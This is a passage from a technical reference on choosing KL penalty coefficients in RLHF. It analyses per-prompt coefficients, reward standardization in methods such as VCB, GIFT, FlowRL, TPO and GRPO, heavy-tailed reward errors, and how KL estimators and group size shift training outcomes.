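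The divergence no longer depends on the learned spread σ(x). How far the policy should move depends on how much the responses differ in true reward (τ) and how well the learned reward tracks those differences (κ). Using the same β for every prompt is right if the learned reward is the true reward, so that κ = 1 and τ = σ. Equal KL budgets are right if the product κτ is the same on every prompt. The reliability rule assumes that the learned reward differs from the true one only by independent error, which makes κ = √ρ and τ = σ√ρ. If the correlation κ is zero or negative, the policy should stay at the reference, since no positive coefficient can make the learned reward useful.

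### Three test prompts

Suppose that each of three prompts has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy:

- **Formatting.** A user asks for a recipe. Every rater prefers numbered steps to bullet points, and the reward model learns a gap of 4.
- **Chest pain.** A user asks whether new chest pain can wait until morning. Only 62% of raters prefer the answer that recommends urgent care, so the gap is 0.5.
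- **Reward error.** Two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 4 higher because of a phrase it wrongly associates with quality.

The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response. The equal budget is 0.41 nats, the average divergence with β = 1. For the reliability rule, we assume that ρ is 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three prompts. We multiply each gap by ρ, although the derivation of this rule assumed Gaussian rewards.

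| Prompt | One β = 1 | Equal budgets | Reliability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Chest pain | 62% | 92% | 56% |
| Reward error | 98% | 92% | 50% |

With the same β for every prompt, almost 98% of the total divergence comes from the formatting preference and the reward model's mistake. The divergence on formatting does no direct harm, since users get the layout they like, so it is wasteful only if divergence is undesirable in itself. The reliability rule doesn't reduce it, because the reward for formatting is accurate even though the prompt is unimportant.

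On the chest-pain question, equal budgets do best, but only because the majority of raters are right. If 62% had preferred a reassuring but wrong answer, the policy would give that dangerous answer 92% of the time under equal budgets. The reliability rule uses a stronger penalty to keep the policy close to the reference, which is risky here because the reference gives the dangerous answer half the time. Asking doctors to judge the responses would help more than any choice of coefficient.

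Only the reliability rule handles the reward error correctly, and it does so because we gave it ρ = 0 as an input. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part and shows that RLHF tilts the policy toward both. It includes an example in which training makes acceptable responses less common, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not repair the reward. The paper recommends correcting the reward itself.

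### Heavy-tailed reward errors

There are also reward errors that no KL coefficient, however large, can control. A reward is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero.

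For example, suppose that a reward exceeds t with probability e^(−√t) under the reference policy. A policy that gives responses with rewards above 10,000 once in a thousand samples, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises the average reward by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats. Giving responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 samples raises the average by about the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. If such rewards come from errors, the true quality of the output hardly changes, because nearly every response still comes from the reference policy.

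For a heavy-tailed reward, the partition function Z(x) is infinite at every β, so the KL-regularized objective has no maximum, whatever coefficient the prompt is given. The reliability rule avoids this problem only because it assumes Gaussian error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. They caution that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

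A reward model that scores responses of limited length has finitely many inputs, so its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. They could still look heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach, so Kwa and colleagues tested for this. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were close to Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that current reward models have light-tailed errors, but the researchers tested only two models and warn that future ones may differ.

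Besides bounding the reward, another way to prevent the failure is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that is more sensitive to rare responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. It averages a power of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, including the one in the example. The policy whose reward exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand samples has a KL divergence of 0.09 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 86 nats.

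## Dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation

For Gaussian rewards, giving every prompt the same KL budget is equivalent to dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. Several methods build this division into the policy's target distribution, which makes each prompt's KL coefficient proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The KL divergence still varies between prompts because real rewards are not Gaussian and developers estimate the standard deviation from a handful of responses. The experiments published with these methods do not test whether the division itself improves the results.

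### Value-based calibration

The method of Mao and colleagues, value-based calibration (VCB), is a response to a weakness of DPO. Developers often use a reward model to label the training pairs, and DPO then learns which response scored higher but not by how much. VCB uses the scores themselves. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, its loss is

[ γ log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − γ log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) − ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )/σ(x) ]².

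The loss is zero when the difference between the two log-ratios equals the reward gap divided by γσ(x). If this holds for every pair, the policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/(γσ(x)) ) / Z(x).

This is the usual exponential tilt with β(x) = γσ(x), which the theorem for prompt-dependent coefficients covers. The constant γ is the increase in reward, measured in standard deviations, that offsets one nat of KL divergence. VCB does not subtract the mean reward because doing so would not change the tilted distribution.

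Mao and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each dialogue prompt and 16 summaries of each Reddit post from the reference policy. They scored them with a reward model, computed the standard deviation σ(x) of each prompt's rewards, and trained on all the pairs without sampling again. They say that dividing by σ(x) keeps training stable when reward distributions vary between prompts.

Their 2024 experiments used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and γ = 0.05. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs, VCB's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on the HH-RLHF dialogues and 20.9 points on the Reddit summaries. Two PhD students judged a small sample blind, and their ratings gave margins of 7 and 17 points. Mao and colleagues attribute the larger margin on summaries to a more accurate reward model, which matched 73.3% of human preferences on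 the summaries and 67.8% on the dialogues.

These margins do not isolate the effect of dividing by σ(x), because VCB differs from DPO in several other ways. It uses the size of each reward gap and a squared loss, and it gives extra weight to the pairs it fits worst. It also has a finite target for every pair, whereas DPO treats each of the reward model's rankings as a unanimous preference.

The paper and its appendix contain no ablation that removes σ(x). Mao and colleagues varied γ, the sampling temperature and the weighting of badly fitted pairs, and found that GPT-4 rated the model noticeably lower without the extra weighting. An ablation of σ(x) would only need to replace it with its average over all prompts and leave the rest of the loss unchanged. The target would then be the standard RLHF optimum with a single β, and any difference in quality would come from varying the coefficient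 between prompts.

### GIFT standardizes the log-ratio too

Wang (2025), in *GIFT*, standardizes both sides of the comparison. The method's full name is group-relative implicit fine-tuning. For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the current policy and computes two numbers for each one: its reward r, and its log-ratio ℓ = log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). It subtracts the group's mean from each quantity and divides by the group's standard deviation. The loss is the average squared difference between the two standardized values:

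E[ ( (r − μ_r)/σ_r − (ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ )² ].

Standardizing DPO's implicit reward, βℓ + β log Z(x), within each prompt removes the KL coefficient β. Subtracting the prompt's mean removes the second term and leaves β(ℓ − μ_ℓ). Dividing this by its standard deviation, βσ_ℓ, cancels β and leaves (ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ. Standardizing the log-ratio ℓ alone gives the same result.

A theorem in the 2026 revision of the paper identifies the policies at which this loss is zero. It relies on the fact that two quantities have identical standardized values exactly when one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If the loss is zero on a prompt, then

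ℓ = (σ_ℓ/σ_r) r + c,

and exponentiating gives

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (σ_ℓ/σ_r) r(x,y) ) e^c.

The probabilities must sum to 1, so e^c has to equal 1/Z(x). The policy is therefore the RLHF optimum with coefficient

β(x) = σ_r(x)/σ_ℓ(x),

where both standard deviations are under the trained policy. The theorem requires that the rewards on each prompt are not all equal. In practice, training discards prompts on which every sampled response gets the same reward.

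Wang interprets the formula as a KL coefficient that adapts to each prompt and that the variances determine. But the theorem's first part shows that the loss does not determine the coefficient at all. At the RLHF optimum for any positive β, the log-ratio is r/β − log Z(x), which is a positive multiple of the reward plus a constant, so the loss is zero. The three-response prompt from the start of this reference, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, illustrates this:

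| β of the optimum | Probability of the best response | σ_r | σ_ℓ | σ_r/σ_ℓ | GIFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first policy barely differs from the reference and the last has nearly collapsed onto one response, yet GIFT's loss is the same for both. The ratio σ_r/σ_ℓ recovers the coefficient in each row, but only after we know the policy, so it measures the coefficient that training reached and does not select one. Wang concedes in the paper's limitations that the theorem does not determine which of these policies training converges to.

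An example in the paper's appendix shows how easily the formula can mislead. It takes a policy with log-ratios of −1, 0 and 1 on responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so β(x) = 1. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 doubles β(x) but leaves the policy unchanged. Wang takes the doubling as confirmation that the coefficient tracks the reward spread, but it happens only because the coefficient is now expressed in a unit half as large.

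VCB avoids this problem because its target fixes the standard deviation of the log-ratio, measured over the reference policy's responses, at 1/γ on every prompt. GIFT doesn't constrain this standard deviation, so it can end up large on one prompt and small on another for reasons unrelated to the rewards. If training starts from the reference policy, every log-ratio is zero at first, and the spread that develops depends partly on the learning rate and the number of updates. Once the two sets of standardized values match, the gradient is zero, so the loss doesn't move the policy toward a different β(x). Wang describes β(x) as measurable but reports no measurements of it from the experiments.

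### GIFT's results

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models with GIFT and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that also standardizes rewards within a group of responses. The rewards came from a public reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks on which a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model. Each has a version that adjusts the score statistically, for length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard:

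| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 30.8 | 29.1 | 2.5 | 1,989 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.3 | 38.3 | 3.2 | 2,203 |
| 7B, GIFT | 48.8 | 72.4 | 3.0 | 4,291 |
| 32B before training | 43.5 | 35.8 | 4.4 | 1,754 |
| 32B, GRPO | 53.1 | 60.8 | 7.7 | 2,369 |
| 32B, GIFT | 61.4 | 78.5 | 15.3 | 3,327 |

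GIFT did better than GRPO on AlpacaEval at both sizes and on Arena-Hard at the larger size. These gains are not evidence for a per-prompt coefficient, because both methods divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. The methods differ in their loss functions, and only GRPO uses clipping to limit the size of each update.

GIFT's responses were also 95% longer than GRPO's for the 7B model and 40% longer for the 32B model. Adjusting for length cuts GIFT's lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval from 34 points to 13 at 7B and from 18 to 8 at 32B. The remaining lead may be a real improvement in quality, but any of the differences in training could have caused it.

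To counter the reward model's preference for long answers, Wang divided each reward by the square root of the response's length. This factor varies between responses to the same prompt, so it changes the shape of the tilt as well as its strength. Offsets are also no longer harmless. Adding 10 to all of a prompt's raw scores would favor short responses and subtracting 10 would favor long ones, because the offset would change the reward of a 100-token response by 1 but that of a 10,000-token response by only 0.1.

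Wang also reports that GIFT learned faster than GRPO and two related algorithms on competition mathematics. In those runs, GIFT's loss used the reference policy, while all three baselines had a KL coefficient of 0 and therefore used no reference policy. The comparison again provides little evidence about how the coefficient should vary between prompts.

### FlowRL and target policy optimization

FlowRL, a method for training reasoning models, also puts standardized rewards in the exponent. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, wanted a policy that produces many different good solutions instead of repeating one. They standardize the rewards of eight responses per prompt and begin with the loss

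( log Z_φ(x) + log π_θ(y|x) − 15 r̂(x,y) − log π_ref(y|x) )²,

where r̂ is the standardized reward and Z_φ is a small network that learns the partition function. The loss is zero when the policy is the reference policy tilted by exp(15 r̂). They call the 15 β, but it multiplies the reward, so the KL coefficient is its inverse, σ(x)/15. This is close to VCB's 0.05σ(x), except that FlowRL computes the standard deviation from the responses of the policy in training, so the target can move as the policy changes.

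The loss that Zhu and colleagues actually train with has a further change. To prevent very large gradients on long responses, they divide both log-probabilities by the number of tokens, |y|. Setting this version to zero gives

log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = |y| ( 15 r̂(x,y) − log Z_φ(x) ).

The tilt now depends on response length. If two 1,000-token responses differ by one standard deviation in reward, the target shifts their log-odds by 15,000 instead of 15. The partition function also no longer cancels between responses of different lengths. A per-prompt KL coefficient can reproduce this target only if all responses have the same length.

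With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhu and colleagues tested FlowRL with and without a correction for responses sampled from an earlier version of the policy, and they tried replacing the 15 with other values. They did not test FlowRL without standardization, so we cannot tell whether standardization contributed to the improvement.

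Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, gives the clearest argument for standardizing. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 rank three responses in the same way as scores of 100, 0 and −100, but exponentiating the second set makes the target almost deterministic. If the units are arbitrary, so is the difference between the two targets. The method, TPO, gives each sampled response a target probability proportional to

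π_old(y|x) exp( u/η ),

where u is the standardized score and η = 1 by default. The policy π_old is the one that generated the current samples, so TPO starts each round from the latest policy and not from a fixed reference.

This difference means that η does not set a final KL coefficient. Suppose each round fits its target exactly and a prompt's reward spread stays at σ(x), as it would with Gaussian rewards. After k rounds, the policy is the starting policy tilted by exp( kr/(ησ(x)) ), so its effective coefficient relative to that policy is ησ(x)/k. Ten rounds at η = 1 have the same result as one round at η = 0.1. This may be one reason TPO's performance depends so little on η. On a toy sequence-reversal task, Kaddour found that training with η from 0.25 to 2 always reached 1% error within 141 steps, while training with η = 4 took 260.

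### Prompts with the same standard deviation

Standardization gives every prompt a reward spread of 1, so the quadratic rule predicts the same divergence, 1/(2γ²), on all of them. The actual divergence also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The table shows the KL divergence of the optimal policy, in nats, on five prompts whose rewards all have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy:

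| Reward distribution | γ = 1 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, higher one 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two values, equally likely | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Spread evenly over an interval | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian | 0.50 | 200 |
| Two values, higher one 1% of the time | 4.56 | 4.61 |

At γ = 1, the divergence on a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time is 14 times that on a problem it solves half the time. If the reference policy's success rate is p, the gap between the two reward levels is 1/√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations, which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. The optimal policy solves the problem with p = 0.01 more often than the one with p = 0.5, 99.6% of the time compared with 88%. It solves a problem with p = 0.1 less often than either, 76% of the time.

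There's no obvious reason to want this ordering. It arises because the standard deviation is small for both very easy and very hard problems, so dividing by it gives both a low KL coefficient, although the policy can change much only on the hard ones.

VCB sets γ = 0.05, which is far outside the range where the quadratic rule applies. On a Gaussian prompt, the target policy's average reward would be 20 standard deviations above the reference policy's, and the divergence would be 200 nats. The reference policy would produce a response that good about once in 10^89 samples. On the table's other prompts, the divergence is between 0.01 and 4.6 nats.

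The trained models were probably far from these targets. At γ = 0.05, a reward difference of one standard deviation should multiply the odds between two responses by e^20, or about 485 million. Mao and colleagues made one pass through the data with learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶, and do not report the resulting KL divergence. The formula γσ(x) describes the policy that minimizes their loss, so their trained models' effective coefficients could have varied differently between prompts.

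Developers who want equal divergences could instead search numerically for the β(x) that makes each prompt's divergence equal a given budget, provided the budget is below the prompt's ceiling. But they would need to estimate the whole reward distribution. With only eight sampled responses, the method of Aouad and colleagues could not give a divergence above log 8, or 2.1 nats.

### Small samples

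Even the standard deviation is hard to estimate from so few responses. For Gaussian rewards, VCB's estimate, σ̂(x), is typically off by 26% with 8 samples and 18% with 16. Underestimates distort the predicted divergence more than overestimates of the same size, because the divergence is proportional to 1/σ̂(x)². Averaged over possible samples of size n, the predicted divergence is n/(n − 3) times what the true standard deviation would give. This factor is 1.6 for the dialogues (n = 8) and 1.2 for the summaries (n = 16), and it would be 4 with four samples.

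VCB computes σ̂(x) once, so an error in a prompt's estimate persists throughout training. GIFT draws a new group of responses each time it returns to a prompt, so some of the errors can average out. Wang tried groups of 1 to 32 responses and found that accuracy rose with group size but improved little above 16.

For verifiable rewards, the estimate can be wrong in a more systematic way, because sometimes no possible group of responses gives a value close to the true one. Suppose a problem has a 1% success rate, so the true standard deviation is 0.0995. A group of eight responses contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. If the group contains one correct answer, the estimate is 0.33, which is more than three times too large but is still the smallest nonzero estimate a group of eight can give.

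When exactly one response in a group of K is correct, its standardized reward exceeds the others' by K/√(K − 1). With η = 1, TPO therefore multiplies the odds of the correct response against an incorrect one by about 21 if K = 8 and about 3,200 if K = 64. The implicit KL coefficient thus depends on the group size, which developers usually choose based on cost. In Kaddour's experiments on a toy task with sparse rewards, increasing the group size from 4 to 64 reduced TPO's final error from 8.9% to 0.36%. Kaddour points out that larger groups both contain more successes and sharpen the update, so this result doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

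### Near-zero spreads

Like equal KL budgets, standardization magnifies differences that do not matter. In any group whose rewards are not all equal, the best and worst responses are at least two standard deviations apart, however close their original scores. With γ = 0.05, VCB therefore targets a shift of at least 40 in the log-odds between them. If eight correct answers to a question about a country's capital differed in score by a thousandth of a point because of punctuation, the target would still strongly favor the highest-scoring one over the lowest. Kaddour acknowledges the same weakness in TPO, whose target is very sharp if one response scores 0.001 and the rest score 0.

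The exponential makes these errors worse. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) points out that the ratio of the target policy to the old policy grows as exp(A/β), where A is a response's estimated advantage, roughly how much better it is than average. Overestimating the advantage can therefore change the target greatly. The paper analyzes an alternative target that favors high-scoring responses less aggressively than the exponential one under some conditions.

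The methods differ in what they do when all of a prompt's rewards are equal, so their standard deviation is zero. GIFT discards such prompts. TPO sets all the standardized scores to zero, which makes the target equal to the old policy. The sample code for VCB has no safeguard and would divide by zero. TPO's rule avoids this error, but its update jumps from zero to full strength as soon as the rewards differ at all.

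Adding a constant c to each prompt's standard deviation would remove the jump. The coefficient becomes β(x) = γ(σ(x) + c), which approaches γc on prompts with a small spread and is close to γσ(x) on prompts with a large one. A sensible c would be about the size of the reward model's random error on a prompt, which developers could estimate by training the model several times and comparing its scores. They could instead average each prompt's estimated variance with the mean variance over all prompts, giving the prompt's own estimate more weight when it is based on more samples. Both methods compare rewards between prompts, so they work only if a reward difference of a given size means roughly the same thing on each prompt. Full standardization doesn't require this assumption.

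## How GRPO's normalization changes the KL penalty

GRPO standardizes each prompt's rewards but usually does not rescale the KL penalty, so the effective KL coefficient on a prompt is β times the standard deviation of its rewards, as in value-based calibration. But GRPO measures that standard deviation under the policy being trained, so the coefficient changes as the policy improves. With 0-or-1 rewards, the coefficient is at most β/2, and it falls toward zero as the success rate approaches 1.

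### How GRPO works

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath models, and DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO simplifies PPO, which trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward the policy will earn. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

In each round, GRPO samples a group of G responses to a prompt from the current policy, π_old, and gives response i the advantage

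A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

It then looks for a policy π that maximizes the group's average of

[ π(y_i|x)/π_old(y_i|x) ] A_i,

minus β KL(π‖π_ref). This makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO also clips the probability ratio to limit how far the policy moves in one round.

In a large group, the average of the reward term is (E_π r − μ_old)/σ_old(x), where μ_old and σ_old(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π_old. Multiplying the whole objective by σ_old(x) and dropping the constant gives

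E_π r − β σ_old(x) KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective with an effective KL coefficient of βσ_old(x). Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point this out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* and note that as a policy concentrates on a single response, σ_old(x) shrinks and the penalty weakens relative to the reward.

With Gaussian rewards, the coefficient stays at its initial value because tilting the policy does not change the rewards' standard deviation. When rewards take only two values, tilting generally does change it, so the coefficient changes too.

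### Fixed points for 0-or-1 rewards

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the case of a 0-or-1 reward. If the current policy succeeds with probability p, a correct response has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one −√(p/(1 − p)), so the gap between them is

1/√(p(1 − p)).

This gap is never less than 2, whereas without the division it would always be 1. The effective coefficient is therefore at most β/2.

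Suppose that each round finds the exact optimum for the current advantages. The policy after the round is the reference policy with the odds of a correct answer multiplied by exp(gap/β). Its success rate, p_new, satisfies

p_new/(1 − p_new) = [ p_ref/(1 − p_ref) ] exp( 1/(β√(p(1 − p))) ),

where p_ref is the reference policy's success rate. The new success rate determines the gap for the next round. Training settles at a fixed point, where p_new = p.

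With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.1, the success rate starts at 0.1 under the reference policy and moves to 0.757, 0.534, 0.452 and 0.453, where it stays. This value satisfies the formula, since a success rate of 0.453 gives a standard deviation of 0.498 and a gap of 2.01, and multiplying the reference odds of 1/9 by e^2.01 gives odds of 0.83, or a probability of 0.453. Without division by the standard deviation, the success rate would be 0.232. The KL divergence is 0.41 nats with the division and 0.07 without it.

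Value-based calibration would divide by the reference policy's standard deviation of 0.3 throughout, which would give a success rate of 0.757. GRPO ends at a lower rate because the standard deviation it divides by rises as the success rate moves toward one half.

The equation has another solution at 0.967, but training does not settle there. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by

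(2p − 1)/(2β√(p(1 − p))).

This factor is −0.09 at 0.453, so errors shrink quickly, and 2.6 at 0.967, so they grow. A policy whose success rate starts slightly below 0.967 falls back to 0.453, and one that starts slightly above it goes to 1. At a success rate of 1, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero, so Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance, which gives a fixed point extremely close to 1.

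Mroueh proves that every fixed point has a higher success rate than the reference policy. But if β is too small, the only fixed point is the one near 1, and the KL penalty does not limit the success rate at all. Rearranging the fixed-point equation gives the smallest β for which there is another:

| Reference success rate | Smallest β with a fixed point well below 1 | Success rate at that β without the division |
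|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 4.14 | 0.92 |

At β = 1, the division therefore has a larger effect on a problem that the reference policy solves half the time than on one it solves 10% of the time. With the division, the success rate goes to 1 instead of 0.73 on the easier problem, and to 0.45 instead of 0.23 on the harder one.

The same equation applies to any prompt with two reward levels, because standardization removes the original gap. The narrow and wide prompts from earlier, with gaps of 0.5 and 4, therefore end with the same policy. At β = 2, the GRPO policy gives the better response 76% of the time on both, compared with 56% and 88% without dividing by the standard deviation.

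Coefficients in practice are usually much smaller than those in the table. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default of 0.04 in TRL, a widely used training library. At such values, the target success rate is close to 1 with or without the division. Even at β = 0.1, the target for the undivided reward on a problem with p_ref = 0.1 is only one wrong answer in about 2,400. For 0-or-1 rewards and a small β, the division therefore mostly affects how quickly training approaches the target.

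Mroueh tested the theory by training a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions, estimated from 50 samples per question, rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those where it began at 0%. The average distance from the predicted fixed points shrank during training and then leveled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

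This experiment could not have confirmed a fixed point like 0.453. At β = 0.1, the equation predicts a success rate of essentially 1 on any question that the reference policy solves even once in a million attempts. The final average of 37.5% means that many questions were too hard for the model, that training ended well before reaching the fixed point, or both.

### The usual KL estimator

The calculations so far assume that training follows the exact gradient of the KL penalty. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the penalty to its loss. With u = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), the estimate for a sampled response is

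u − log u − 1.

The KL estimator's average over the policy's own responses equals the KL divergence, but *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that differentiating the estimator gives the wrong gradient. The exact penalty pushes a response's probability back toward the reference with strength β log(π/π_ref), while the estimator does so with strength β(1 − π_ref/π). The two are close when the policies are similar. If training has made a response 100 times as likely as under the reference, the exact strength is 4.6β but the estimator's is only 0.99β. If the response has become 100 times less likely, the strengths are −4.6β and −99β, where the negative sign means that the penalty raises the probability.

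At a stationary policy, this pull balances the advantage of each response. Setting A(x,y) = β(1 − π_ref/π) and solving for the policy gives the result that Vojnovic and Yun derive for large groups:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / ( 1 − (r(x,y) − μ(x))/(βσ(x)) ),

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the reward's mean and standard deviation under π itself. The effective coefficient βσ(x) is still there, but the function that reweights the reference policy is 1/(1 − z) instead of the exponential e^z. The stationary policy is therefore not an exponential tilt of the reference policy with coefficient βσ(x).

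The estimator's pull is always less than β, so a response can keep a positive probability only if its advantage is below β. For a 0-or-1 reward, the trained policy's success rate must therefore exceed 1/(1 + β²), provided the reference policy sometimes succeeds, however rarely. At β = 0.04, the bound is 99.8%.

For the problem with p_ref = 0.1 at β = 1, the estimator and the division both raise the final success rate:

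| Reward term | Exact KL gradient | Usual estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided by σ(x) | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Divided by σ(x) | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Liu and colleagues recommend replacing the estimator with half the squared log-ratio, ½(log u)², which has the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. Vojnovic and Yun suggest weighting the original estimator by π/π_old, which also restores the exponential form. Both changes leave the factor σ(x) in the coefficient.

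Both analyses treat a whole response as a single choice, but implementations apply the estimator to each token. This creates a further difference that matters for the experiments below.

### Small groups

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a small sample, so a response's average advantage also depends on group size. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the response with the higher reward has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, no matter how much their rewards differ. If the rewards are equal, both advantages are zero.

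For a 0-or-1 reward and groups of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation has no effect on the KL coefficient. If the prompt's success rate is p, a correct response has an advantage of 1 when the other response is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. An incorrect response has an average advantage of −p. The gap between these averages is 1 at every success rate, as it is without the division.

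With the exact KL penalty, β = 1 and p_ref = 0.1, the success rate therefore settles at 0.23 for groups of two and 0.42 for groups of eight, and it approaches 0.45 as groups grow. Developers who change the group size to save computation also change the strength of the KL penalty.

### Subtracting the penalty from the reward

PPO usually handles the KL penalty differently. It subtracts the penalty from each response's reward, which gives the shaped reward

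r̃(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

Without standardization, this has the same average gradient as an exact KL penalty in the loss. If GRPO standardizes the shaped reward, however, it divides the penalty as well as the original reward. In a large group, the average update is

(1/σ̃(x)) × the gradient of [ E_π r − β KL(π‖π_ref) ],

where σ̃(x) is the standard deviation of the shaped reward. The division changes the size of the update but not the point at which it vanishes. If the policy is unrestricted, its stationary point is the usual RLHF optimum with coefficient β, whatever the prompt's reward spread. When prompts share a network, the division still changes how much weight each prompt has.

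Dividing the shaped reward by its standard deviation breaks down at the KL-regularized optimum. There, log(π/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z(x), so the shaped reward r − β log(π/π_ref) is β log Z(x) for every response, and its standard deviation is zero. Close to the optimum, standardization scales up tiny differences in shaped reward to unit standard deviation.

On the problem with β = 1 and p_ref = 0.1, the optimal success rate is 0.232. The shaped reward of correct responses is 0.068 higher than that of incorrect ones at a success rate of 0.22, and 0.045 lower at 0.24. Standardization changes these differences to 2.4 and −2.3. The advantages therefore stay large as the policy nears the optimum and reverse sign when it passes it, so updates of a fixed size will repeatedly overshoot.

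A related problem arises when every response in a group has the same original reward. Such a group has no reward signal, so only the ordinary KL penalty acts when the penalty is in the loss. When the penalty is in the reward, the shaped rewards differ only by β times the log-ratios, and standardization cancels β. A coefficient of 0.0001 then produces updates as large as a coefficient of 1, unless a constant added to the standard deviation prevents it. These groups are common; with five responses per prompt and a 90% success rate, 59% of groups are all correct.

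### The arcsine objective

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, start from a different objective and conclude that the penalty does not belong in the reward. For a 0-or-1 reward and a large group, GRPO's average reward gradient is the gradient of the success rate p divided by √(p(1 − p)). This is also the gradient of

2 arcsin √p,

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). In effect, GRPO maximizes this increasing function of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. The function is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a success rate from 0 to 0.1 adds 3.2 times as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5.

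With an exact KL penalty in the loss, the objective on a prompt with success rate p is 2 arcsin √p − β KL. Setting its derivative to zero gives the same equation as Mroueh's fixed points. For β = 1 and p_ref = 0.1, the objective is 0.64 at the reference policy, 1.06 at p = 0.453, 0.69 at p = 0.967 and 0.84 at p = 1, so 0.453 is the maximum and 0.967 is a local minimum. Training with small enough steps would raise p from 0.1 to 0.453 without first overshooting to 0.757.

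Yao and colleagues say that putting the KL term in the reward distorts this objective, because the division then rescales the penalty too. Their calculation is correct, but whether this is a distortion depends on the objective developers want. The penalty belongs outside the standardization if they want 2 arcsin √p minus a fixed penalty. But if they want the standard RLHF objective, putting it outside changes the coefficient from β to βσ(x). Yao and colleagues use the standard objective later in the paper, when they derive the form of the optimal policy.

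They identify a separate problem with the usual penalty in the loss. It is applied to each token separately, so it ignores how the choice of an early token affects which tokens come later and how far those tokens depart from the reference policy. Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the original reward and then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This gives the correct gradient for the arcsine objective with a KL penalty, so the effective coefficient is still βσ(x).

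Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 math problems, with five responses per prompt. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the two larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts:

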